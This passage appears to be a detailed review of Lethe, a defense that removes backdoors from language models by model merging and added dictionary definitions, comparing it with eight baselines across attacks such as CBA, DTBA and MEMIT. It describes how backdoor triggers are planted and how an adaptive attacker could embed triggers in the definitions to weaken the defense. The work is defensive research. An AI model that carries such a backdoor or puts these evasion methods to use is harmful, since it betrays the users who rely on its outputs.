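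The August 2025 version includes three similar cases, about finding a partner for a bank robbery, putting a date-rape drug in baked goods and hacking into a server. These examples show that added definitions can coincide with a refusal where merging alone did not produce one, but not that this happens often. Across the DTBA test on this model, definitions lowered the ASR only from 17% to 16%. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, a second attempt without definitions might also have produced a refusal in some of the four cases.

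### An attacker who knows the dictionary

WordNet is public, so an attacker can predict which definitions the defender will add. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who extracts the keywords and definitions in advance and embeds the trigger in the definitions. For CBA on Emotion with Llama-2, the ASR after the complete defense was 13.5%, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary attack, and CDA was 91.3% instead of 93.0%.

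The team calls the rise modest, but 13.5% is slightly higher than the 12.9% that merging alone achieved against the ordinary attack. The attacker had therefore canceled the benefit of the definitions, and merging probably provided nearly all of the remaining protection. The team does not explain how the attacker gets the altered definitions into the prompt, since the defender runs the lookup. The attacker may train the model on examples that already contain definitions, so that the trigger works alongside them.

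### Languages and specialized vocabulary

Chen and colleagues designed and tested Lethe for English-language models and leave other languages to future work. A defender using another language would need a comparable dictionary and a way to split the text into words. Specialized English may also cause problems, because a general dictionary could miss the technical meanings of words such as "string" and "list" in programming. The tests of each step cover classification and conversations but not the programming task.

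## How Lethe compares with other defenses

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe, with both merging and definitions, against eight other methods. Lethe usually left the lowest ASR, and its lead was largest against CBA, the attack that requires two trigger words. Fine-tuning usually produced a more accurate model than Lethe, and in some tests it did better on both measures.

### The eight baselines

- Fine-tuning trains the suspect model further on clean data, in these tests for three passes.
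- Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that respond least to clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor relies on them, and then fine-tunes what remains.
- NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's internal attention patterns.
- BEEAR looks for a shift in the model's internal representations that causes harmful behavior, then trains the model to behave safely despite that shift.
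- CleanGen works while the model is generating text. According to *CleanGen* (2024), backdoored models give unusually high probabilities to the attacker's content, so the method replaces suspicious tokens with those of a reference model.
- Wanda shrinks a model by removing the weights that contribute least to its calculations, in these tests half of them.
- Model editing uses ROME, which is also one of the eight attacks, to overwrite an association in the weights.
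- Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having one model draft several tokens at a time and a second model check them.

Only BEEAR and CleanGen began as backdoor defenses for large language models. Wanda, ROME and speculative decoding were designed for other purposes, and NAD's inventors built it for convolutional networks, which mainly process images. Chen and colleagues had to cut NAD's batch size from 64 to 2 to fit language models into memory. They also ran BEEAR on classification, although their survey of defenses lists it only for text generation.

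Speculative decoding is a particularly weak baseline because it is designed to reproduce the main model's output, which should include the backdoor. In most tests it did reproduce the backdoor, but for the DeepSeek model under MEMIT on Emotion, the ASR fell from 98.3% to 78.8%. With 2,000 test messages, that drop is too large to be due to chance, so the implementation may not have preserved the model's output.

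Chen and colleagues note in *Plato's Form* that the editing method ROME can remove a backdoor if the defender supplies examples of both the triggered and the desired behavior. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't supply these examples. The Lethe paper does not specify which associations the team edited.

### Where Lethe wins and loses

The table below shows results for the five most relevant baselines on selected tests. Each cell gives the ASR and then the CDA, in percent. CleanGen applies only to text generation.

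| Test | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | BEEAR | CleanGen | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, Llama-2, Emotion | 100.0 / 91.3 | 100.0 / 93.1 | 14.0 / 78.9 | 17.1 / 89.8 | 83.4 / 89.8 | – | 3.1 / 93.0 |
| CBA, DeepSeek, Emotion | 100.0 / 93.0 | 96.2 / 93.4 | 37.2 / 91.3 | 54.9 / 90.8 | 14.1 / 91.7 | – | 1.2 / 93.4 |
| MEMIT, Llama-2, SST-2 | 100.0 / 70.4 | 0.0 / 90.1 | 54.4 / 74.6 | 35.2 / 83.7 | 6.8 / 81.5 | – | 1.3 / 70.6 |
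| ROME, GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 99.5 / 57.9 | 69.4 / 73.8 | 36.1 / 57.0 | 9.6 / 56.6 | 17.8 / 85.9 | – | 0.5 / 63.0 |
| DTBA, Llama-2, chat | 38.0 / 95.0 | 18.5 / 96.0 | 3.5 / 93.5 | 14.5 / 94.5 | 8.5 / 92.0 | 9.0 / 97.0 | 8.0 / 94.0 |
| DTBA, DeepSeek, chat | 75.0 / 74.0 | 55.0 / 84.0 | 85.0 / 74.0 | 69.0 / 71.0 | 26.0 / 76.0 | 11.0 / 91.0 | 16.0 / 85.0 |
| AutoPoison, DeepSeek, chat | 5.0 / 93.0 | 2.0 / 96.0 | 2.0 / 96.0 | 0.0 / 83.0 | 0.0 / 92.0 | 0.0 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 79.0 |

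Across five models, five attacks and two datasets, Lethe had the lowest ASR in 38 of the 50 classification tests. Against CBA, it had the lowest ASR in all ten tests, between 1.1% and 8.9%, while fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 54.8% in nine of them. Clean training data rarely contains CBA's two trigger words together, so fine-tuning may do little to change the model's response to them, whereas merging changes the weights directly.

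Fine-tuning had both a lower ASR and a higher CDA than Lethe in 10 of the 50 tests. Four of these were on Llama-2, against MEMIT and the layerwise attack LWP on both datasets. Against LWP on Emotion, for example, fine-tuning left an ASR of 0.3%, compared with Lethe's 2.0%.

#### Conversations and code

The results for conversations are closer. On the DeepSeek model, CleanGen left an average ASR of 6.0% over the three attacks, compared with 6.7% for Lethe. CleanGen's average CDA was 92.0%, compared with 85.3% for Lethe. The DeepSeek results are the most informative because they cannot come from Lethe's 2024 version. On Llama-2, fine-pruning left an ASR of 3.5% against DTBA, compared with 8.0% for Lethe, but that Lethe figure probably comes from the 2024 version. With 100 test conversations, differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

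Chen and colleagues used Lethe's clean model as CleanGen's reference, so CleanGen needs no extra trusted data. A defender who has already trained the clean model for Lethe could try both methods. However, CleanGen has to use two models whenever it generates text, whereas merging produces a single model.

The results for GPT-J in conversations contain errors. The main comparison mislabels the model as GPT2-XL and lists Lethe's ASR against DTBA as 0.3%. The breakdown of Lethe's two steps lists it as 3.0%, which is more plausible for a test of 100 conversations. At 3.0%, Lethe ranks second behind Wanda (1.0%) instead of first. For VPI, the main comparison has 0.2% and the breakdown has 2.0%.

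In the programming test, both Lethe and CleanGen stopped Llama and DeepSeek from producing the planted line. On Llama-2, CleanGen left an ASR of 1% and Lethe left 4%. The test is a poor measure of how much ability the models lost, because they solved only 7.3% to 12.8% of the problems before any defense was applied.

### The Defense Score

Chen and colleagues rank the defenses by the Defense Score, the harmonic mean they also used to compare merging methods:

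DS = 100 × 2 · (1 − ASR) · CDA / [(1 − ASR) + CDA]

For MEMIT on Llama-2 and SST-2, Lethe's ASR of 1.3% and CDA of 70.6% give

DS = 100 × 2 · 0.987 · 0.706 / (0.987 + 0.706) = 82.3

Fine-tuning scores 94.8 when its ASR is zero and its CDA is 90.1%. The score is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low, so an ASR of 100% gives a score of zero however accurate the model is. Fine-tuning therefore scores 0 for CBA on Llama-2 and Emotion, while Lethe scores 94.9.

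Chen and colleagues report that Lethe has the highest overall score. For classification, this lead depends on CBA. The table below averages the published ASR and CDA figures over the five models and two datasets, then calculates the score from those averages:

| Defense | ASR, all five attacks | CDA, all five attacks | Score, all five attacks | ASR without CBA | CDA without CBA | Score without CBA |
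|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.8% | 91.3% | 82.5 | 10.5% | 90.8% | 90.1 |
| BEEAR | 14.0% | 83.2% | 84.6 | 8.1% | 81.0% | 86.1 |
| Lethe | 2.7% | 82.9% | 89.6 | 2.3% | 80.6% | 88.3 |

Fine-tuning has the highest score of the three when CBA is excluded, but it isn't the better choice, because a defender doesn't know which attack they face and Lethe's ASR is much more consistent. The score also weights security and accuracy equally. Someone guarding against a dangerous backdoor may accept losing ten points of accuracy to lower the ASR from 10.5% to 2.3%, while someone sorting film reviews may not.

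### Does Lethe maintain accuracy?

Chen and colleagues write that Lethe almost always limits the loss of CDA to less than 3%. This loss is measured against the backdoored model, which the attack may already have damaged. After the ROME attack, GPT2-XL classified 57.9% of ordinary film reviews correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Lethe raised this to 63.0%, which counts as an improvement but is still poor. The same model can do much better on this task, since it scored 91.6% under the CBA attack before purification.

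Fine-tuning had a higher CDA than Lethe in 47 of the 50 classification tests. The gap was small for CBA and LWP but large for the three attacks that edit weights directly, where fine-tuning averaged 90.0% and Lethe 77.2%.

A likely reason is that the edited models had little or no training on the task. On Llama-2, their CDA before defense was 68% to 76%, compared with about 91% under CBA, which plants its backdoor during task training. Merging such a model with a clean one would dilute what the clean model had learned. If so, these tests also fit Lethe's threat model poorly, because the service in that threat model is supposed to train the model for the user's task.

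#### Testing models without a backdoor

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a similar measurement problem in image models. Researchers usually measure the harm a defense does by the drop in the poisoned model's accuracy, but this depends partly on how well that model performed before the defense. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran each defense on a "twin", a model with the same training but practically no poisoned data.

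For one attack, a benchmark's training schedule never lowered the learning rate, which left the models less accurate than they could have been. Three defenses based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the twins, which had no backdoor to remove, by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule, the same defenses lowered accuracy by 0.78 points, so the apparent benefit of removing a backdoor had come from finishing the models' training.

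Chen and colleagues ran Lethe on two Llama-2 models without backdoors. On Emotion, CDA rose from 92.4% to 92.7% for the model trained with LoRA and fell from 91.6% to 91.0% for the fully fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that Lethe does little harm to a well-trained classifier, but it doesn't show how Lethe affects weaker models or performance in conversations.

The AutoPoison test on DeepSeek is close to such a check for conversations, because the attack worked only 5% of the time. Lethe lowered CDA in this test from 93% to 79%, mostly because of the added definitions.

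### Training time

Chen and colleagues timed the defenses on Llama-2:

| Defense | Training for Emotion under CBA | Training for chat, three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 227 minutes | 153–162 minutes |
| NAD | 174 minutes | 160–183 minutes |
| CleanGen | – | 104–109 minutes |
| Editing | 47 minutes | 39–42 minutes |
| Fine-pruning | 38 minutes | 27–31 minutes |
| Lethe | 34 minutes | 19–23 minutes |
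| BEEAR | 30 minutes | 18–21 minutes |
| Wanda | 18 minutes | 12–13 minutes |
| Speculative decoding | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |

Looking up definitions added almost nothing to the model's running time. Lethe took 13 minutes to process the Emotion test under CBA, and the other purification methods took 12 to 14.

Fine-tuning may have had ten times as much clean data as Lethe, which could explain both its higher accuracy and its longer training time. Chen and colleagues state that NAD and fine-pruning used 10% of the clean data, but they give no figure for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made three passes through all 16,000 Emotion examples, it processed 48,000 examples, compared with 6,400 for a clean model that makes four passes through 1,600. That 7.5-fold difference is close to the 6.7-fold difference in training time.

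CleanGen's times are also hard to explain. It took about five times as long to prepare as Lethe, which should not happen if it used the clean models already trained for Lethe.

### Missing comparisons

The baselines do not include the defenses most similar to Lethe. Chen and colleagues object that the model averaging of Arora and colleagues needs several matching models, which is a fair objection to averaging six models but not to averaging two. They give no reason for leaving out Fine-mixing, although a defender who can use Lethe already has everything Fine-mixing needs.

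The most important missing baseline is the clean model by itself. Its accuracy appears in neither version of the paper nor the artifact's instructions. If the clean model reached 90% on Emotion, it would be more accurate than the merged model in all three Llama-2 tests with edited weights, where Lethe's CDA was 82.4% to 84.3%. If it reached only 75%, merging would be recovering useful knowledge from the suspect model.

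This would be easy to measure, because Chen and colleagues provide a command that trains the clean model and tests it after each pass through the data.

### A later test by largely the same team

No independent team appears to have published a test of Lethe. The closest to one is *Plato's Form*, in which Chen and colleagues use Lethe as a baseline for their newer defense, ProtoPurify, but six of that paper's seven authors also worked on Lethe.

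Lethe did much worse in these tests. Both papers test it against CBA on Emotion with Llama-3-8B, starting from a backdoored model with an ASR of 100% and a CDA of about 94%. The Lethe paper reports an ASR of 1.7% and a CDA of 90.7% after purification, while the later paper reports 10.5% and 72.5%. On SST-2, CBA still had an ASR of 57.8% on Llama-3-8B and 75.9% on Mistral-7B, another open model, after Lethe was applied.

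In *Plato's Form*, Lethe's attack success rate averaged 30.9% over all 40 classification tests, compared with 12.2% for ProtoPurify. Chen and colleagues also classify Lethe as an ineffective defense for conversations.

Different settings could explain part of the gap, and researchers may put less effort into tuning a baseline than into tuning their own method. Fine-tuning's results differed just as sharply between the two papers. Under CBA on Emotion, it left Llama-2 with a CDA of 93.1% in the first paper and Llama-3-8B with 43.3% in the second. Even so, defenders have good reason to test Lethe on their own model and data before relying on the original paper's figures.

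*Plato's Form* also cites the Lethe paper as saying that Lethe typically needs hundreds of minutes of training per model, but the times reported in that paper are 19 to 34 minutes.

### Newer purification methods

ProtoPurify removes backdoors more selectively than Lethe. Its operators first train many pairs of models, one clean and one with a known backdoor, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. They average these differences to get a "prototype" of how backdoors change the weights. For each suspect model, ProtoPurify splits the change from the pretrained weights into simple components and shrinks those that most resemble the prototype. It leaves the lower layers unchanged to protect general language ability.

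Lethe's merging, by contrast, weakens every change that the clean model does not share, whether malicious or useful. ProtoPurify needs the original pretrained model but no clean data for the user's task. Once the prototypes exist, purifying a model takes 5 to 10 minutes, so the initial work makes more sense for a company that checks many models than for someone with one suspect model.

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* also searches for features that backdoors share, but without a clean reference model. The method plants several different backdoors in copies of the suspect model and compares each copy with a clean counterpart. Changes that recur across the copies form a "signature" that identifies suspicious components. The defender disables those components and lightly fine-tunes the model to restore its fluency. The method could suit someone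 who downloaded a model and has no trustworthy version of its base.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Locphylax, a defense that adds known backdoors to the suspect model. Lin and colleagues found that the unknown backdoor and the new ones cluster together in the model's internal representations. Because the defender knows the new triggers, they can train the model to respond normally to them, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. The method left an average ASR of 4.41% and kept clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original model's. Those figures come from different tests than Lethe's, so they do not show which method is better.
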